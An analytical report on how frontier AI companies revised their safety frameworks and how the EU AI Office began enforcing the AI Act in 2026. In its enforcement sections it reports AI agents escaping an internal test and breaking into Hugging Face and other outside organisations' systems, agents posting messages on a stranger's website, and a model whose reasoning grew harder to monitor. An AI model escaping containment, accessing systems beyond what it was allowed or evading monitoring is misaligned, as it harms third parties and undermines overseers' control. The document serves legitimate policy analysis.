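xAI's February 2025 document was only a draft, and one might expect the final version of 20 August to be firmer. In fact xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout. In the draft it had committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version it "may" give "vetted and qualified" red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications, which would let them read about the safeguards but not test them. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "may notify". Only weeks earlier xAI had signed the EU code's safety and security chapter, which requires outside testing in most cases. xAI therefore weakened a promise in its own framework just after accepting a stricter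 version of it from the EU.

Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025. Most of the changes that Stelling and colleagues found made the text less specific.

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
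| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| CBRN weapons | Mentions scientific protocols and self-replicating agents | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Safety case after release | Google DeepMind "will" update it | Google DeepMind "may" update it if monitoring shows a need |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

If a model made AI research go two and a half times as fast as in 2020–2024, an outsider who learned that figure could have argued from version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework that the model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could reply that it does not consider the acceleration substantial, and the outsider would have no number to cite against it.

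Stelling and colleagues also read version 3.0 as allowing Google DeepMind to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk to that from competitors' models. They write that version 2.0 had no such provision, but this slightly overstates the change, because version 2.0 already let the company skip some protocols if other developers did not adopt them. Version 3.0 applies similar reasoning to the release decision itself, where it matters more.

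Neither company explained these changes in a change log. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, but outsiders have no way to tell.

Google DeepMind also covered more risks than before. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, it addressed harmful manipulation, which version 2.0 did not include, and misalignment in general, where version 2.0 had dealt with deliberate deception. Harmful manipulation and loss of control are two of the four risks that the EU code makes compulsory, and Google had signed the code by early August. The timing suggests that the code influenced the list, though Google DeepMind was already studying both problems.

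### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

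| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ASL-3 ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
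| Being in a position to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and models with dangerous goals |

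The last row shows most clearly what Anthropic gave up. Its own plan lists projects, while the recommendation describes a result. Anthropic could complete every project and still be unable to argue that the model was safe, and the plan would not then require it to stop.

The policy does require a delay in some circumstances, which an appendix on competitors describes. All of these circumstances involve a "highly capable" model, one that reaches the threshold for automating research.

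1. Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.
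3. In all other cases, the policy does not require a delay.

The first duty therefore ends if there is a close competitor, and the second ends if even one competitor is careless. Doubt also favours continuing, because both duties depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies. Under version 2.0, by contrast, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

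A milder rule covers individual safeguards. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic added two kinds of publication in the same version. One is a Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant further risks. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also acknowledge a significant risk even when competitors' models pose the same one. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

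Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic then shows the reviewers a nearly complete version and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they don't disclose its confidential information.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an assessment. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in this argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but this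 can't replace an independent review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two, one of which was merely to launch security research projects. A later goal was more demanding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company planned to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. A measurable goal with a deadline can evidently get work done without being binding, although Anthropic itself judged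 whether it had succeeded.

### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is the collective-action problem that led to the earlier marginal-risk clauses. Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

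- Test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
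- One company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

The third reason is sound for level 5 but does not explain why Anthropic also made level 4 a recommendation. Ambiguity does not require a weaker rule either. Anthropic reported that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It complained that unclear results did not persuade anyone else to act, which is a problem for its political strategy more than for its own safeguards.

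Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report another of Anthropic's arguments. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any policy under which a company judges itself has this defect. Having an outsider judge whether a model has crossed a threshold would also remove the defect, without weakening the consequences of crossing it.

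### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics have a strong case on the wording. The opening of version 2.2 states the commitment without exception, and the marginal-risk clause appears only in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Some of those people now doubt Anthropic's newer promises too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others argue that the old commitment was firmer than "implied" suggests.

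The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic removed a rule that it was close to having to apply. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence. Reaching the threshold would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic was not avoiding the subject, since it had published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 along with the announcement.

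The marginal-risk clause had made Anthropic's pause conditional since October 2024, but Anthropic could use the clause only if it found that a competitor was being careless. Version 3.0 lets it continue without that finding whenever the evidence about its competitors is unclear. If Anthropic justifies continuing partly by marginal risk, it must report what it did to encourage regulation, but it no longer promises to invest significantly in that effort.

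Williams and Freund of GovAI began with a "rather negative" view of version 3.0 but became more positive. They compare three options for a company that cannot make a model safe enough while its rivals press ahead. It could pause and fall behind. It could formally keep its promise to pause but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option, and note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that no other company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

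They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have signalled to the public and governments that something was seriously wrong, whereas a report that describes the risk as too high and then justifies the release will attract much less attention. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

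Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but they omit a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and required the board, the trust and an outside reviewer to approve any exception. That would have addressed competition without making continued development the norm.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
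|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research and Anthropic's freedom to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction, and guarantees full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

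Version 3.2 strengthened outside control the most, since a body other than management can now start a review. The sentence on pausing added little. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company would "strongly consider" a pause even when the appendix does not call for one, but it could always have done that.

The research threshold has been the hardest to define. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example of the second test, effective compute that normally grows ninefold a year would have to grow 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

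Version 3.4 also excludes cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed to fourfold a year without the tools but stays at ninefold with them, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, however much the tools contributed, because it is trying to detect research that keeps accelerating as each advance speeds up the next.

The test covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction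 of the company's research.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached the next research threshold without the required safeguards, unless it invoked its exception. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out its own plan for automated research, including the security projects, the monitoring and an outside review. It must delay only if the evidence about its competitors fits one of the two cases in the appendix.

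### Separate documents for regulators

Companies have also begun to write frameworks specifically to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 began to require large developers to publish one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls it the first such plan from a major AI company. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses both Californian and EU law. For companies without a framework of their own, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) provides a draft based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53.

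Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks and to use other documents to meet legal requirements that differ from it. It probably also wants to limit its legal risk. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a company for violating its own framework, so an ambitious promise is safer in a document that the law does not treat as the company's official framework.

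The split has already produced different lists of risks. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy drops nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer mentions cyberattacks, which earlier versions had kept under investigation. Williams and Freund found no explanation for either change. The compliance framework covers nuclear risks and cyberattacks, so it is now broader than the voluntary policy on these subjects.

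Anthropic has also signed the EU code, and a comparison with its voluntary policy shows that each contains promises the other lacks.

| Promise | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model only if its risks are acceptable | Not a general rule | Required by Measure 4.2 |
| Stop developing a model that is too dangerous | In two narrow cases | Probably, but open to dispute |
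| Have outsiders test or review the evidence | In some cases | Before release, with two exceptions |
| Assess models used only inside the company | Yes, if they pose significant further risks | Not unless the company places them on the market |
| Publish a full risk assessment | Every three to six months, with redactions | Only a summary, and only if necessary |
| Protect staff who report violations | Yes, with an anonymous channel | Only as an example of a healthy risk culture |

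The legal text now contains the stronger promise not to release a dangerous model, while the voluntary text contains the stronger promises on publication and internal models. Firm promises not to develop a dangerous model are now hard to find in either. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) presents the company frameworks alongside the code's Measure 5.1, which requires appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life. This requirement supports the case for a legal duty during development but does not settle when training must stop.

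The two texts could also conflict. Suppose Anthropic writes in a Risk Report that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and that it will release a new model anyway because competitors' models are just as dangerous. The voluntary policy permits this if the board and the trust agree. But under the EU code Anthropic must show that the risks from its own model are acceptable, and the AI Office could quote the Risk Report against it. That would give Anthropic a reason to write less candid reports, which would weaken the main replacement for the pause commitment.

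### The frameworks against Seoul's paragraph IV

Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, a company agrees to set out its process in advance, to continue only if the remaining risk stays below its threshold, and otherwise not to develop or deploy the model. The table gives a date for each framework because companies revise them often.

| Framework | Promise to stop | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
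| Anthropic (July 2026) | Delays development and deployment in two cases | Depends on competitors; no duty when the evidence is unclear |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Halts development at a "critical" threshold until it has specified safeguards | Has a marginal-risk clause |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Sets conditions for halting both | No firm promise; considers competitors' risk |
| Meta (July 2025) | Stops development if safeguards fail | Only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
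| xAI (August 2025) | "May" shut a system down | Entirely discretionary |
| Microsoft, G42 (2025) | Set conditions for halting both | Weakly worded, according to SaferAI |
| Amazon (2025), Naver (2024) | Set conditions for halting deployment | Nothing on development |
| Magic (2024), NVIDIA (2025) | Set conditions for halting development | Nothing on deployment |
| Cohere (2025) | None | Lacks both parts |

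None of these frameworks contains everything in paragraph IV. OpenAI's comes closest, because its halt on development does not depend on competitors unless OpenAI invokes the marginal-risk clause. The eight signatories without a framework for severe risks have not published the process that the paragraph calls for.

Anthropic started with the strictest rule and moved furthest from it. Whether this breaks the Seoul pledge depends on how one reads the preamble's permission to change approach. If the permission covers paragraph IV, Anthropic has complied, because it announced the change and explained it at length, though it has abandoned the substance of its promise. If the permission covers only methods, version 3.4 of its framework no longer satisfies the pledge.

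Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to lower their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several leading companies had weakened their pause commitments, which fits that concern. But Google DeepMind and xAI had loosened their frameworks months before Anthropic did, so competition may explain the trend better than imitation.

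### A delay without a pledge

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up.

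Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under its old policy. It has now slowed down under a weaker one, though Amodei presented the measures as voluntary rather than required by the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes laws to govern the pace of development and hopes to formalise Anthropic's own steps over time. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

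The company was under pressure when it acted. It had gone public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, the day before, critics led by the Center for AI Safety had published a statement on the risks the company was taking, and that the statement has gathered over 1,000 signatures. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on news of the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that any pause would ruin a company.

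A voluntary delay can protect people just as well as a promised one while it lasts. The difference will appear in January, when Anthropic decides whether to resume. Under Paragraph IV, the company would compare the remaining risk with a threshold it had set in advance, whereas Amodei's condition is that the company be satisfied with its own progress.

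## Enforcement by the EU AI Office since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. In the first four months it demanded information from leading developers and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December it had announced no formal proceedings, findings of a breach or fines against any developer.

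### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of new models must meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate, request corrective measures and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules on evaluations and proceedings enter into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply too |

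For the first year, a company that neglected Article 55 was breaking the law, but the Commission had no power to punish it. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, calls the AI Office's approach in that period "very cooperative".

Particle News' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules for ChatGPT and Gemini Take Effect* gives August 2027 as the date from which the AI Office can fine companies over existing models. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, is one such model. The extra time matters little for the most capable models, because companies replace them within months.

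The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, did not change these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The main provision the amendment removed for general-purpose models was the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Massa, Grech and Scicluna, of the law firm WH Partners, warn companies not to mistake the postponements for a relaxation of the Act. European business leaders had asked for a two-year delay in July 2025, and the amendment granted most of it for high-risk systems but none for the models that the EU code covers.

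### From a question to a fine

The Commission has four main powers:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures, which may go as far as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It can request extra safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
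4. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

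In Seoul, companies promised to decide themselves whether to keep a model off the market. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the European market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it has finished a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. For a large developer, losing access to that market would probably be worse than a fine.

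Under the same regulation, inspectors can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have all the access that the company's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would trace what the inspectors do. This is valuable because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them.

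When the Commission chooses an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, since developers often hire them.

If the Commission decides to seek a fine, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company can ask to see the file and has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the conduct if it was continuous.

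A company can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. This turns voluntary promises into binding ones more directly than anything in the EU code, because the company's own wording becomes enforceable. So far, no company is publicly known to have made such a commitment.

### The first requests

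The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered three subjects:

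- how companies protect their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

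Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said they included only some developers of the "most advanced" models because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients, along with more than 30 other companies. That figure probably comes from the copyright questions, which the AI Office sent to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. It is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about severe risks.

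The question about outside evaluators suggests that the AI Office used the EU code as its guide, since Article 55 does not mention them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that, in a second inquiry, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. These are probably the inquiries that Uuk's newsletter reported in November. They do not amount to formal proceedings, because the Commission can use its investigative powers before opening any.

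### Staff, advisers and tip-offs

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. In June, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The figures of 36 and over 40 may count slightly different groups. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

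The code's drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to 5 to 15 companies at a time, so 36 people would mean two to seven per company. That is enough to read reports and ask good questions, but few for running independent tests on every major release. The Commission can request extra safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation, so the size of this unit may limit enforcement more than the wording of the law does. The Commission was still recruiting for the AI Office in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

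Outside experts provide some of the capacity the AI Office lacks. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing and evaluation, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it on systemic risks. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the code's safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue an alert about a model by a simple majority, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures.

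The AI Office also needs people to tell it what companies leave out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels that it opened in August:

- People who work with a developer can report possible violations securely through a whistleblower tool.
- Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can report its developer.
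- Anyone can complain about a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

The whistleblower tool partly makes up for the code's weak protection of staff, and the code's chairs had recommended something like it. The complaint tool is less useful for severe risks because the Commission describes it as covering AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the models behind them. A research group that found a flaw in a company's biological testing might have no obvious form to fill in, though it could still write to the AI Office.

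### From a broken promise to a breach of Article 55

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking its own safety framework. It has to connect the broken promise to a duty in the Act. Suppose a company that has signed the EU code promises that outside experts will try to defeat a model's biological safeguards before release, and then releases the model without any such test. The Commission would have to establish four things:

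1. The promise was in the framework that the company gave the AI Office under the code.
2. The company departed from the code by ignoring its framework and by skipping outside testing.
3. As a result, it failed to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods or to mitigate a systemic risk, as Article 55 requires.
4. It did so intentionally or negligently.

The case can fail at any of these points. The company may have made its promise only in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic can now do. It may have revised the framework before the release, or it may qualify for one of the code's exceptions. It can also argue that it made an honest judgement, and negligence would be hard to prove because the field has no agreed standard of acceptable risk.

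The third point is the most difficult, because departing from the code does not by itself break the Act. If the company's own staff had tested the model, the Commission would need evidence that their testing was inadequate, probably from an evaluation under Article 92.

The strength of the case depends on the promise.

| Broken promise | Could the Commission punish it? |
|---|---|
| To protect model weights from theft | Probably, if security was inadequate, because Article 55 covers security expressly |
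| To test a model for dangerous abilities before release | Probably, because Article 55 requires evaluation |
| To have outsiders test it | Perhaps, if the company's own tests fell short |
| To keep risk below the company's own threshold | Perhaps, but the Commission must show that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk |
| To stop training a model that the company never releases | Probably not, because of the exemption for research |
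| To publish the full framework | No, because neither Article 55 nor the code requires it |

In Seoul, companies clearly stated the promises nearest the bottom of the table. The law is strongest on security and testing and weakest on pausing and publication.

By contrast, punishing a company that does not cooperate is simple. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request for information is punishable in itself. The Commission would only have to prove that the company gave no answer or a misleading one, not that its model was dangerous. The first fine may well be for a bad answer, which would still be useful because every other power depends on accurate information.

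### The Hugging Face break-in and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their cybersecurity abilities and got into part of Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

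Accounts differ on how the EU found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. The official was better placed to know, and Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office. Benifei's broader complaint is still partly justified, because the Commission depended on the company to tell it.

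Under the code, a company must file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this only from Hugging Face's announcement, its deadline was 21 July, the day it made its own public statement. If it knew sooner, the deadline was earlier. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report in July, because its power to impose fines began on 2 August.

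Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank CEP, that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because the test was internal and the model was unreleased. Huxiu notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

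Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, reach the opposite conclusion about this incident but warn that the duty may not cover future ones. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel. Küsters leaves out a fact that supports their view of the July incident. More than one model took part, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released in Europe, so further testing of it was not testing before release. OpenAI would have had a much better argument for staying silent if only the unreleased model had escaped.

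The AI Office has two possible answers even in that case. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's systems were real. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is not much like a planned trial. The better answer is that the code already requires some work before release, including risk assessments during development, which would make little sense if the law did not cover anything before launch. But a court may hold that a company's duties for a model begin only if it plans to sell it, and some of the most capable models may never go on sale.

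It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two further cases involving OpenAI's agents. In May, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm that. In the second case, the agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI filed no formal report on either case, although the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with the company.

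OpenAI may have been within its rights. The code's categories mostly cover harm that has already happened, such as a death, a damaged power grid or a serious security breach. An AI agent that escapes from a test, leaves a few messages on a stranger's website and does no lasting damage does not clearly fit any of them. Yet such an escape is the best early warning of loss of control, one of the code's four compulsory risks. The code therefore requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model but does not clearly require them to report a brief loss of control.

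The AI Office has tried to encourage more reporting. It published a template for serious incidents involving models with systemic risk and assures companies that filing a report does not mean admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In early September the Commission publicly urged developers to take reporting seriously. Later that month OpenAI announced an internal process for reporting misaligned behaviour faster and disclosed more cases.

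The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. It also discussed self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. News of the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic came five days later. Anthropic's case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin reports that Euronews called the inquiries the first test of the Act's limits, and that either company could contest the requests by arguing that its tests were exempt research.

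As a simpler solution, Küsters proposes that the Commission state, in the code or in guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that happen before release. Guidance would be quicker, but it cannot override an exemption in the Act. If the courts read Article 2(8) broadly, only the EU's legislators can close the gap.

### Who defines what is safe

Much of the code's effect depends on how the AI Office interprets its open-ended terms. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published its report on Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility for systemic risk within a company. The report interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, its place among related rules, and its purpose. It also considers the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect.

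The method of interpretation can change the result. If a company assigns risk monitoring to someone who reports to the head of research, the wording might allow it, since companies may choose their own structure. But the job exists to check the people who build the models, so a reading based on purpose would probably require more independence. Proportionality supports requiring less independence at a small company, which may not have enough executives to separate every role.

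The report also covers resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. These are easier to verify than a "healthy risk culture", because the AI Office can ask how many people a risk team has and how much computing power it can use. The report does not bind a court. Its main value is that a company can no longer easily claim not to have known what the commitment meant.

Such interpretation does not yet cover the most important definitions. Martino Lena, who argues that the AI Office is enforcing companies' own ideas of safety, gives an example from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused dangerous tasks in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks. This is cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses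 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% by the other. If a systemic risk tier begins at 50%, the model would be in the tier at one company and below it at the other.

In the same report, OpenAI acknowledges that it had found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. It released Astra anyway and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle whether that was acceptable, because the answer depends partly on how much risk a society is willing to take.

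She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where a company has to make such a judgement. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why, so that the AI Office could compare their decisions and notice which ones stood apart. This would make the refusal problem visible at once, but it would not set a limit on risk, and a company could comply by carefully explaining a bad decision. The AI Office could also act before the code is revised by using Article 91 to ask every developer how it counts refusals, as long as it needs the answer to assess compliance.

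Hungary has proposed a more intrusive remedy, putting EU safety teams inside leading AI laboratories. Inspectors can already get the same access as a company's employees, but only for a particular evaluation and after a formal decision. A permanent team could watch a company choose its tests and thresholds and learn of an escaped agent without waiting for a report. Anthropic has already committed to hosting outside evaluators, so the idea is workable, at least with a willing company.

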